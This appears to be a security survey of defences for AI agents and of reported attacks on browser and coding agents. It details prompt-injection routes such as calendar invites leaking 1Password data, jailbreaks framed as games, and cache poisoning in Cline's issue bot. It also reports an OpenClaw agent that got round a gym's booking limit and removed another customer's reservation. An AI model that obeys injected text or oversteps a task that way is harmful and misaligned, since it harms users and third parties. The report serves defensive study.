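Tool-call classifiers suit developer agents because nobody can list every safe command in advance. They protect source code, files and infrastructure from many hostile or careless actions, but they are not enough for assets such as software signing keys, where a single loss can be disastrous. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, ran synthetic attacks against Anthropic's classifier and recommended improvements. The classifier's miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%.

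### What people notice when they approve actions

Many agents ask the user for approval before they send, spend or delete something. This protects an asset only if users notice harmful requests, and several experiments suggest that they often don't.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its classifier can replace prompts. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were the same throughout.

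People are no better at noticing when an attacker has already compromised an agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants a compromised agent for tasks such as choosing a job candidate or managing email. Only 8.6% noticed the attack, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could perceive AI risks. Technical experts were more susceptible in some scenarios, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output.

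*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prompts help. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals from invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

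Each of 80 volunteers made 12 decisions using one of four kinds of prompt. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The share fell to 43.3% when the prompt showed the exact tool arguments, and to 32.5% when it also showed the user's original instructions and a full log. With a prompt that stated the combined consequence of the steps, the share fell to 24.2%. This last drop could be due to chance, since the adjusted difference from the log prompt was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. With the more informative prompts, volunteers also took about twice as long to answer and refused slightly more legitimate requests.

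These volunteers caught far more harmful actions than Anthropic's testers did, even with the conventional prompt. One likely reason is that half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. Real use is closer to Anthropic's experiment in this respect, so a security team should not expect its own users to match the volunteers' higher catch rate.

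*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three designs for supervising an agent, including one in which people set rules in advance, which should reduce the number of prompts. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who were asked to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. People who first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked about 40%.

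The rules had little effect because participants chose "ask me" for 81% of them, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the agent asked. Some of those approvals may have been sensible. For example, nearly everyone allowed an unrequested but mostly harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison.

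Users are under strong pressure to stop reading approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed software practitioners and found that time and fatigue affect how closely people watch an agent.

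User confirmation is therefore most useful in consumer and browser agents for actions that are rare and easy to recognise, such as a payment or a change to an account's recovery address. It works badly for developer agents that raise dozens of prompts a day and for cloud agents that run while nobody is present. Users seem to give more attention to decisions that are fewer and larger. In Anthropic's usage data, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, though they may reject some plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

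### Limits on tools and credentials

A limit on an agent's access works even if nobody notices the attack. For this reason, *MATRA* (2026), a study of OpenClaw, describes sandboxes, lists of permitted tools and read-only database roles as more effective than detectors. These controls protect credentials, records and infrastructure. They are most practical for enterprise and cloud agents with a fixed job, because an administrator can work out what access the job needs. Running a browser agent logged out similarly limits what it can access during a session.

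Restrictions fail when another route leads to the same harm. In *MATRA*'s analysis, a container stops the agent's commands from contacting the network, but data can still leak through chat messages or links. In the *AGATE* experiments, the number of attack chains that reached their goal through a reading tool rose from 3 to 8 after one OpenClaw deployment restricted running commands. This is a good reason to retest every route after closing one, although the two counts do not show how many attacks moved from one route to the other.

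Narisetty and colleagues tested whether a limit of this kind survives an adaptive attack. They used Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about tools and their arguments, with a small open-weight model on part of the AgentDojo benchmark. The attack succeeded in 25.8% of test cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. They then designed an attack against the only part of Progent that uses a language model, which writes the rules, and this attack succeeded in 2.6% of cases. This is encouraging, but they tried only one adaptive design, and it may have been less persuasive to the agent than the original attack. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on deterministic controls.

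In this test, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. On the workplace tasks, completion fell from 56.3% to 28.5%, although no attack had succeeded there without the defence. The drop might be smaller with a larger model, but a team should measure both effects on its own tasks before it adopts strict rules.

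### CaMeL step by step

A limit on tools often cannot distinguish a legitimate email from one that leaks a file. Defences that track the origin of data address this problem. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 with Google DeepMind. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with a plan that finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and tells him about a meeting:

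1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message. The model never sees what is in the channel.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and returns only the kind of value the program asked for, in this case an email address.
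4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. Bob's address has a label showing that it came from the channel.
5. Before each tool call, a security policy checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

Suppose a stranger has posted hostile instructions in the channel. The instructions cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote it never reads them. They might still lead the quarantined model to return the stranger's address instead of Bob's, which is why CaMeL needs labels and policies as well as two models. A policy that accepts recipients only from the user or a trusted contact list would stop the message, but it would also do so if the address really were Bob's, so the user would lose some legitimate uses.

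CaMeL can protect private data, payments and records in enterprise systems with clearly defined tools. For example, a policy can check a payment tool's recipient and amount. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends using CaMeL alongside a sandbox.

### CaMeL's results and later work

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the types of injection it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. In other tests of deterministic defences on the same benchmark, task completion fell by up to 30%, so the small loss here partly reflects the model and tasks.

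CaMeL does not stop a poisoned document from causing a false summary, because no tool call breaks a policy. Debenedetti and colleagues also showed that information can leak through the program's behaviour, such as whether it stops with an error, without appearing in a labelled value. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so the labels will be wrong from the start if the user pastes in a stranger's text.

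The design is also awkward for tasks in which the next step depends on untrusted text. If the user says "do whatever this email asks", the privileged model cannot write the program without reading the email. Systems like CaMeL handle some of these cases by asking the user to confirm, which brings back the problem of people approving without looking.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through screenshots. The planning model cannot see the screen, so it must write a branch in advance for everything that might appear, such as a cookie notice. The plans contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The adapted agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

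Attackers could no longer add actions, but they could still mislead the model that reads the screen into choosing a harmful branch. Policies do not help much because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. The same click could close a notice or open a malicious site. CaMeL is therefore much less practical for this kind of browser agent than for an enterprise agent that calls named tools.

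CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any tool runs. In their example, a security team's agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan omitted the approval step, CaMeL would detect this only when the agent tried to disconnect the computer, possibly after a long analysis. CaMeLoT detects the omission at the start and returns an example of how the plan could break the rule, so that the planning model can repair it. The method may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

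Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, question how the drawbacks of defences are usually measured. They point out that ordinary agents often ask for approval before any consequential action, so a fair comparison should count those interruptions. With OpenAI's o3-mini model on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent required to ask for approval in this way finished 24.3% of tasks without needing it. FIDES, an earlier system that tracks labels, finished 50.1%. Their own agent, Prudentia, also tracks labels and finished 59.1%, because its planner has access to the policies and can avoid steps that would break them.

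Another test of Prudentia used WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Attackers diverted an ordinary browser agent in between 14.6% and 61.1% of test cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. The result depends on easy conditions, though. The agent received each page as labelled text instead of a screenshot, and its only tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, so it never had to act on text written by a stranger.

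### AGATE's checks on tool calls

AGATE adds similar checks to existing agents without changing the harness's code. Its threat model separates the model context, the harness and the host assets. The model context contains everything the model reads, including prompts, documents, memory and messages from other agents. The host assets are the files, credentials, processes and outside destinations that tool calls can affect. The checks run in the harness, and text in the model context cannot grant permission.

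The first check determines whether the operator's rules or a genuine approval cover the call. An approval applies to one session and to the exact tool and arguments, so the agent needs a new one if it changes the recipient. By default, an approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses. The second check compares outgoing content with text and file paths the agent has already read, and denies the call if the data would go somewhere the rules don't allow. The third searches for known dangerous patterns, such as commands that erase logs. None of these checks uses a language model to make its decision.

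The experiments used simulated business tools and made-up data. In 12 scenarios involving tasks such as refunds and mailbox maintenance, AGATE recorded 5 authorisation denials when the operator had broadly permitted 22 tools, and 11 when the operator had permitted none. One attack can produce several denied calls, so these counts do not give an attack success rate. In one scenario, the second check denied a request to delete mail permanently, but a later request with rewritten parameters got through.

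That failure illustrates a general weakness of tracking data by its content. According to *APEX* (2026), a label has to stay attached to the data even after the model summarises or rephrases it. CaMeL avoids much of this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model, but developers must build the agent around CaMeL. AGATE is easier to add, although it is also easier to evade.

The second check also interfered with ordinary work. AGATE denied at least one call in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight denials, five were for legitimate reuse of text and two came from mistaken matches between file names. The study did not measure how many tasks failed as a result. A company that processes many documents would need to tune these rules before letting them block calls.

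One comparison in the study makes AGATE look more effective than the evidence supports. The targeted business call appeared in all 12 scenarios on a harness where AGATE could only record calls, but in 2 of 12 on a harness where it could block them. The harnesses also received different instructions, and one of the two remaining calls was legitimate, so the difference cannot measure the benefit of blocking. AGATE best suits enterprise agents, where the operator can set rules that the user cannot override, whereas on a personal device the operator and the user are often the same person.

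### Four defences in a six-agent system

Adding agents to a system creates more places to attack it and to defend it. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built a system that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator divides the work among agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. Paul and Nandy tested 50 attacks on each of 14 routes, which covered user input, tool outputs, messages between agents and manipulation of the orchestrator.

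The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. The first row is the system with only written instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of their origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks on everything entering or leaving an agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
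| Tools limited to each agent's role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four defences | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together reduced overall success from 31.2% to 4.2%. But the last row averages about 3.2% when weighted by the number of routes, so one of the published figures appears to be wrong. The reduction is large whether the final rate is 3.2% or 4.2%.

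No single defence worked well on every route. Signed messages, for example, had no effect on attacks through tool outputs, because the hostile text comes from outside the system. Limiting tools by role lowered the success rate of these attacks only from 43% to 34%. But it also stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, a benefit that a test counting only hijacked agents would miss.

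The large effect of signed messages is harder to explain. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but an agent that has read hostile text can sign a message containing it. The record of each message's origin may explain the drop, though the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the signatures.

The study covers one system and three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The researchers used a fixed set of attacks, which they had refined against the written instructions, not against the four defences. A different arrangement of agents could have routes that the study didn't try, and an adaptive attacker would probably exceed 4.2%. Enterprises can use the table to decide where defences might go, but would need to test their own systems to learn how well those defences work.

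### Whether deterministic controls are enough

Narisetty and colleagues argue that security engineers faced this choice with databases. Attempts to recognise malicious queries proved unreliable, and databases became safer when programmers fixed the structure of a query before inserting the user's text. Narisetty and colleagues expect the same for agents, because a defence that must recognise hostile text can fail whenever an attacker finds a new way to write it. Their best evidence is the twelve defences that adaptive attackers broke. Prudentia's results on WASP also show that a strict control need not make an agent less useful on simple tasks.

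The Frontier Model Forum agrees that security should not depend on detection alone, but it doubts that deterministic controls alone can balance security and usefulness, so it suggests adding classifiers. The drawbacks reported for Progent, AGATE and the computer-use version of CaMeL support this doubt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability.

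People also switch off controls that interrupt them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. For those users, a classifier that catches most dangerous commands would be a large improvement. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect different kinds of work.

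Much of the disagreement is about what happens after a strict control refuses an action. If the agent then asks a person for approval, the protection depends on that person's attention. Kolluri and colleagues count no successful attacks on AgentDojo partly because they assume that a human would reject the harmful calls, and the approval experiments make that assumption doubtful. For assets such as signing keys, a control should therefore refuse outright, with no override during the task. For open-ended work such as coding, it makes more sense to let a classifier handle routine calls inside a sandbox and to ask people only about a few important actions.

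## Reported attacks and failures in browser and consumer agents

People can usually open an untrusted web page without putting their other accounts at risk, largely because browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading data on another. An origin is the combination of a page's protocol, host name and port number. A recipe blog and a bank have different origins, so a script on the blog cannot read the bank balance in the next tab.

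A logged-in browser agent can carry data across this barrier because the rule restricts scripts, while the agent acts like the user. Many useful tasks require it to do so. Lee (2026) gives the example of BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, with a news article in one tab and Gmail in another. When the user asks for an email summarising the article, the agent reads the article, has a language model write the text, and sends the email from the user's account.

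If a stranger had planted an instruction in the article, the agent would read it while having access to the user's mailbox. The stranger wouldn't need a password because the user has already logged in. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) conclude that the barrier between sites is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Developers' own tests show that this resistance is much improved but incomplete.

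### Trail of Bits' trust zones

In January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a threat model for these browsers. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides the system into four trust zones:

- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's working state on the user's device
- third-party servers, which usually run the language model
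- browsing origins, meaning the websites that hold the user's private data, each a separate zone
- the external network, which includes attackers' websites and documents

Help Net Security's *Browser agents don't always respect your privacy choices* describes a study in which seven of eight browser agents sent details of the pages they visited to their providers' servers.

Each tool that the agent uses moves data between zones. Trail of Bits sorts the unwanted movements into four classes of violation.

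| Class | Where the data goes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | From the external network into the chat context | The agent opens a stranger's page or PDF |
| Context in | From a browsing origin into the chat context, and often on to the model provider | The agent reads the user's private data on a website |
| Reverse context in | From the chat context into a browsing origin | The agent logs the user in to a site |
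| Context out | From the chat context to the external network | The agent opens a web address that contains private data |

An injection alone can make the agent give a false answer. If the agent can also send data out of the chat (context out), the injection can leak the conversation. If the agent can bring private data into the chat as well (context in), the "lethal trifecta" is complete. The fourth category, reverse context in, is useful because it covers attacks that change something in the user's browser or accounts without any data leaving.

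Trail of Bits demonstrated attacks on several browsers. The attacks leaked the conversation, personal data from another site where the user was logged in, and the user's location, which the agent inferred from personalised search results. A direct message on Instagram was enough to obtain contact names and parts of other messages. In another demonstration, the agent silently logged the user in to an account the attacker controlled. The user might then enter private information there, believing the account is theirs. A test that only checks whether data leaves the user's account would miss this attack.

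The company did not name the products because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so readers cannot check whether anyone has fixed them.

### The comparison with older web attacks

Trail of Bits compares these attacks to cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script to run on a site that the victim trusts, usually because the site fails to separate visitors' text from code. The script may arrive in a link or be stored on the site, for example in a comment. The Instagram attack resembles the stored version. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the victim's browser send a request to another site, and the browser attaches the victim's login cookie. The attack on another logged-in site worked because agents also reuse these cookies.

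The comparison with web security is more useful for isolation than for handling hostile text. Web developers can prevent most cross-site scripting by converting special characters so that the browser displays a visitor's text instead of running it, but language models have no equivalent conversion. The comparison also understates the danger of forged requests. In the traditional attack, the hostile page can trigger an action, but the same-origin policy usually stops it from reading the reply, whereas an agent can read the reply and pass it on.

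Unpatched browser flaws add to the risk. Many agentic browsers run versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security updates. Help Net Security reports that one agent used a browser 16 major versions out of date.

### Differences between products

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers in early 2026 and found that they differed widely in what their agents could read. When asked about a page, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet all read content embedded from other sites. Microsoft's Copilot in Edge did not, but it freely read other open tabs. Firefox gave its agent only the page's text, after the user clicked a button to summarise the page. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read passwords that the page displayed as dots.

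The researchers studied what a browser would allow after a prompt injection succeeded, and they demonstrated theft of data between sites on Atlas. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack, which is a fair reason not to treat the result as a working exploit. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings, while Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper appeared.

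A later benchmark, from *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), did include prompt injections. Agents handled private data on one imitation website and then visited another that contained hostile text. In the results listed for Atlas, the agent copied the private data to the second site in 99 of 150 runs. It did so in 29 of 30 runs on Google Forms, where the attacker could own the whole page, and in 70 of 120 runs on social media, chat and coding sites, where an attacker may only be able to post. Atlas used GPT-5.5, which is older than the models in OpenAI's recent system cards.

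### The W3C's work

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, began mapping these threats in 2025. *Work Item* (Onofri, 2025) lists four scenarios for AI in the browser: functions that websites can call, browser features such as extensions, agents that operate a browser, and agents that communicate through web protocols.

In a September talk, *Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers*, Onofri (2025), who leads the W3C's security work, divides the system into application, model, infrastructure and data. The model focuses particularly on where outside input enters, whether from the user, other agents or plugins, or external sources such as web pages. The talk's diagram covers prompt injection alongside misinformation, denial of service and ordinary web vulnerabilities. The model is broader than Trail of Bits', which makes it useful for finding overlooked inputs, but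 it gives less guidance on which movements of data a browser should forbid. Onofri also warns against importing a ready-made threat model without validating the results.

W3C's *Threat Model for the Web* (2026), a draft from May, covers the whole web and will inform reviews of new specifications. W3C's *User Agents* (2026), from October, counts AI systems that act on websites as "user agents", the category that includes browsers, and says they owe their users protection, honesty and loyalty. Honesty includes showing users which sources the software relied on, what it did and what resulted. A tester could apply this to an agent that reports that it completed a task but omits a theft. *User Agents* is a group note, which W3C members have not endorsed, so it does not bind any vendor.

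### Comet, local files and a password vault

Two of the best-documented repairs were made to Comet. Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, found that an attacker could put hostile instructions in a calendar invitation, which the agent would read when the user asked for help with the meeting. In one attack, Comet opened sensitive files on the user's computer and sent their contents to the attacker.

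According to Hackread's *PleaseFix Flaw Lets Hackers Access 1Password Vault via Comet AI Browser*, Zenity reported the flaw to Perplexity in October 2025. Perplexity added a deterministic control that blocks the agent from local file paths, and Zenity confirmed the fix on 13 February 2026. This restricts users little, since most browsing tasks don't need those paths.

The other attack reached 1Password, a password manager that works with Comet through a browser extension. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes two outcomes from the same kind of invitation. The agent could send the attacker a stored username and password. It could also change the 1Password account's password and send the attacker the recovery details, which would give the attacker control of every login in the vault. In both cases, Comet gave the user a harmless reply.

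The attack depended on the user's open 1Password session. In Zenity's tests, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and signed the browser in to 1Password automatically. The secret key that 1Password requires on a new device gave little protection because the agent was already signed in and could retrieve the key. Multi-factor authentication would have stopped the attacker from logging in with the new password, but not the agent from leaking entries during the open session.

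Perplexity improved its detection of such injections, made the agent ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions, and let organisations disable it on chosen sites. Zenity says that Perplexity fixed the underlying problem before public disclosure. 1Password said the attack did not compromise its encryption or design, but it added options to turn off automatic sign-in and to ask before filling in a password. Zenity says the two options together would have prevented the attack. 1Password left the defaults unchanged, so only users who know about the options can benefit.

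Vendors have been slower to repair a flaw that affects several products. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in June that the security company LayerX had bypassed the safeguards of AI browsers including Atlas and Comet by presenting its request as part of a game, much like the simulation attacks that spread across settings in Gray Swan's competition. All six products that LayerX tested leaked sensitive data. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reported on 30 June that most of the vendors had not fixed the flaw. Getting a model to recognise every misleading story is a less clearly defined engineering task than blocking file paths.

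### A gym booking with no attacker

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported a case in which a consumer agent harmed a stranger without any attack. A man the report called Andrew had asked OpenClaw to book his morning gym classes. The agent found a way around the gym's booking limit and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. According to Information Age, an Australian technology publication, the agent found that the booking software did not properly check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent removed another customer, told Andrew he had moved from fourth to third, and later said it could not put the other person back.

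The evidence is mostly Andrew's own account and his messages with the agent. He works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers sceptical. The model was reportedly a version of Anthropic's Claude, but nobody specified which. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, said any harness could have produced this behaviour and the latest models from leading developers would usually refuse.

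The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) treated the incident as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user meant. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) makes a similar point about this and other incidents in which agents improvised ways to reach goals that people had set.

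A test limited to outside attackers would miss this failure because there was no hostile text and no attacker's goal. The run might even pass an ordinary test of usefulness, since Andrew did move up the list. A threat model that lists only the user's assets would also miss the failure, because the damage was to another customer's reservation, on a system that neither Andrew nor OpenClaw's developers controlled. The duties the W3C describes don't cover this harm either, because the software owes them to its user. A tester would have to check other people's bookings to detect the failure.

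ASD's advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks would probably not have prevented this case, because booking a gym class looks very low-risk. Its advice to require human approval when an agent affects other users is more relevant. But Andrew would have needed to know that moving up meant removing someone, and the agent told him this only after trying it. The booking company could have prevented the harm, whatever the agent decided, by letting customers cancel only their own reservations.

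### Logged-out browsing, site limits and confirmation

Logged-out browsing protects sessions and accounts better than any other measure available to users. Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser that has none of the user's cookies, history or stored data. A hostile page can still mislead the agent, but the agent has no access to the user's accounts. This also means the agent cannot read email, check an order or do anything else that requires a login. Users can log in again for a particular task, but this takes time and exposes that account while the session lasts. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that users of Atlas's Agent Mode had to switch to a "logged in" state, but the setting then persisted, so someone who changed it for one task could remain exposed during the next.

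Limiting which sites an agent can use can protect the most valuable accounts while leaving others available to the agent. Claude for Chrome blocks some sensitive sites, such as banks, and Comet users can list sites where the agent may not act. People must then use those sites themselves, and a block list protects only the sites on it. Email may be the most dangerous omission, since an attacker who controls a mailbox can reset other passwords. Chrome with Gemini instead tries to limit the agent to sites related to the task. This is more convenient, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not determine how Google decides which sites are related or whether a hostile page could influence the decision.

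Trail of Bits proposes a stricter limit that extends the same-origin policy to agents. An agent that has read nothing from outside could contact any site. After reading one site, it could contact only that site, and after reading two, it could make no requests. This would stop private data from one site reaching another, and ordinary software could enforce it. It would also stop the agent in Lee's example from sending its email, because the article and Gmail have different origins, although Trail of Bits describes the approach as flexible.

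SOPGuard, a system by Wang and colleagues, labels data with the site it came from and asks the user to confirm before the agent writes it to a different site. It eliminated violations in their benchmark, slowed the browser by about 2% to 6%, and had no significant effect on task performance. However, a transfer that the user approves does not count as a violation, so the zero rate doesn't show that people would reject harmful transfers. People in approval experiments often accepted harmful requests, and users who must confirm every email summary could soon start approving them without checking.

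Confirmation works better for rarer actions, such as purchases, messages and account changes, but it interrupts the user and prevents the agent from finishing alone. It also misses leaks that don't look like messages. In the 1Password attack, the agent leaked the data by opening a web address, which triggered no separate request for approval.

An agent must not be able to approve its own actions. 1Password's new prompt appears in a window that the agent cannot see. By contrast, *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested tasks that only required the agent to read something. Text on a page led the agent to a consent screen on another site, where it granted access the user had never mentioned. A website's own consent screen may therefore give the user no protection.

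### Scenarios for a browser or consumer test

Roesner and Kohlbrenner's questions are a good place to start because the answers show what the agent can reach. The questions include whether it can read other tabs, content embedded from another site, hidden text and masked passwords, and whether it remembers earlier conversations. A refusal may come from the browser's design or only from the model's judgement. If it comes only from the model's judgement, a better attack might succeed.

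Wang and colleagues examine theft between sites by pairing private sources, such as banking, email, calendar, shopping, insurance and pharmacy pages, with places where an attacker might receive the data. The attacker owns some of the receiving pages and can only post comments on others. Roesner and Kohlbrenner add a malicious advertisement that tries to read the page around it, and a hostile site that makes the agent submit a form on another site. They also describe poisoned chat history. For example, an agent might visit a fake bank page and weeks later give the user the false telephone number it found there.

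Several sources cover deception that need not look like a prompt injection. In *LoginTrap* (2026), an imitation page prompts the agent to log in before it can continue, and the agent fails if it enters the user's information. The attacker knows neither the task nor the model, which is realistic for a page that anyone might visit. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* argues that earlier threat models missed such social engineering because they covered only prompt injection. *Harness Matters* (2026) includes deceptive page layouts for the same reason, and tests harmful requests from the agent's own user separately.

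Attackers may also use software the user has installed. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that a malicious extension could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. A test that uses only hostile web pages would not cover this kind of attack.

Tests with no attacker should cover private data as well as cases like the gym booking. Wang and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a page that embedded private content from another site, and to write the summary into a box on the outer page. The agent moved the private data to the outer page in every run. It never did so when it visited the two sites separately, with no planted text, so the result can depend on how the pages are arranged. Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* reports that agents also give websites personal information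 the task doesn't require, and that telling them to be careful did not reliably help. Removing the irrelevant information beforehand raised task success by up to 17.9%.

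## Reported attacks and failures in developer and cloud agents

Coding agents differ from browser agents because they run commands. One tool call can change source code, print a password from a file or delete a live database. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) point out in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that an agent on a personal laptop has the same access as its user, including saved logins unrelated to the project.

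How far the damage spreads also depends on how much the agent does before anyone checks. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes six levels of autonomy, from 0 (autocomplete) to 5 (agents that start their own maintenance work). At level 3, the agent begins to run commands instead of only proposing edits, so a mistake can affect the developer's machine or a build server. At level 4, people review only the finished result, so a mistake can reach shared systems before they see it. The same agent can operate at level 2 when a developer approves every change and at level 4 when it works unattended in the cloud, so a threat model should state the level as well as the product.

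### From the repository to the cloud account

Code usually moves from a repository to a developer's machine, then to a build system that tests and packages it, and finally to a cloud account where it runs. Each step crosses a trust boundary.

A repository may contain text from anyone who has contributed to it. Many agents also read instruction files in the repository and follow them for the whole session, so an unfamiliar project can supply instructions as well as code. An agent running on a developer's machine can access local files and keys. The build system often holds the credentials for publishing software, and an attacker who compromises it can reach everyone who installs the product. The cloud account holds running services and customer data, and it accepts commands from anyone with a valid token.

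Attacks and accidents don't have to follow this order. In one case below, a stranger could reach a build system without touching a developer's laptop. In another, an agent found a token on a laptop and used it to delete a cloud database without going through the build system. A threat model that covers only the normal route for code would miss both.

### Commands in a project's settings

Projects often come with settings files for the developer's editor. In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, such a file could define commands to run when the agent finished its turn. The security company Rapid7 lists a flaw, present in versions before 3.0.0 and fixed in that release, that let Cursor run these commands without asking for specific approval. The entry channel was the project folder, and the assets were the developer's files and account access. An attacker could have read local data or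 escaped the agent's sandbox.

A prompt injection test could easily miss this attack, because the editor runs the commands whether or not the model has read the file. The agent could also create the settings file itself, so a prompt injection that only made it write one small file could lead to commands running outside the sandbox. Testers should identify files that the agent can write and other software will later execute.

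Another Cursor flaw did depend on the model. According to *CVE-2026-31854 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, hostile instructions on a website could make the agent run commands if the attacker could also bypass Cursor's list of permitted commands. Version 2.0 fixed the flaw.

Other coding agents have similar problems with project settings. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws in seven agents. The flaws let a repository run commands on the developer's machine through settings for Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. Four of them had no patch when the article appeared, so developers who had to open unfamiliar projects needed an isolated environment even if they had installed every update.

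### A public issue page and a publishing token

In December 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, set up Claude to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) on their GitHub page. Any GitHub user could post an issue, and Claude could run shell commands while analysing it. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), this setup exposed the credentials for publishing Cline.

The sorting job could read the source code but not change it. However, it shared a cache of reusable files with the nightly job that published new versions. An attacker who took over the sorting job through a prompt injection could plant files in the cache. The nightly job would later use them, giving the attacker control of that job and access to its publishing credentials.

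Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until Khan disclosed it publicly on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which people install its command-line tool. A management page showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. On 17 February, someone used it to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw on users' machines. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later.

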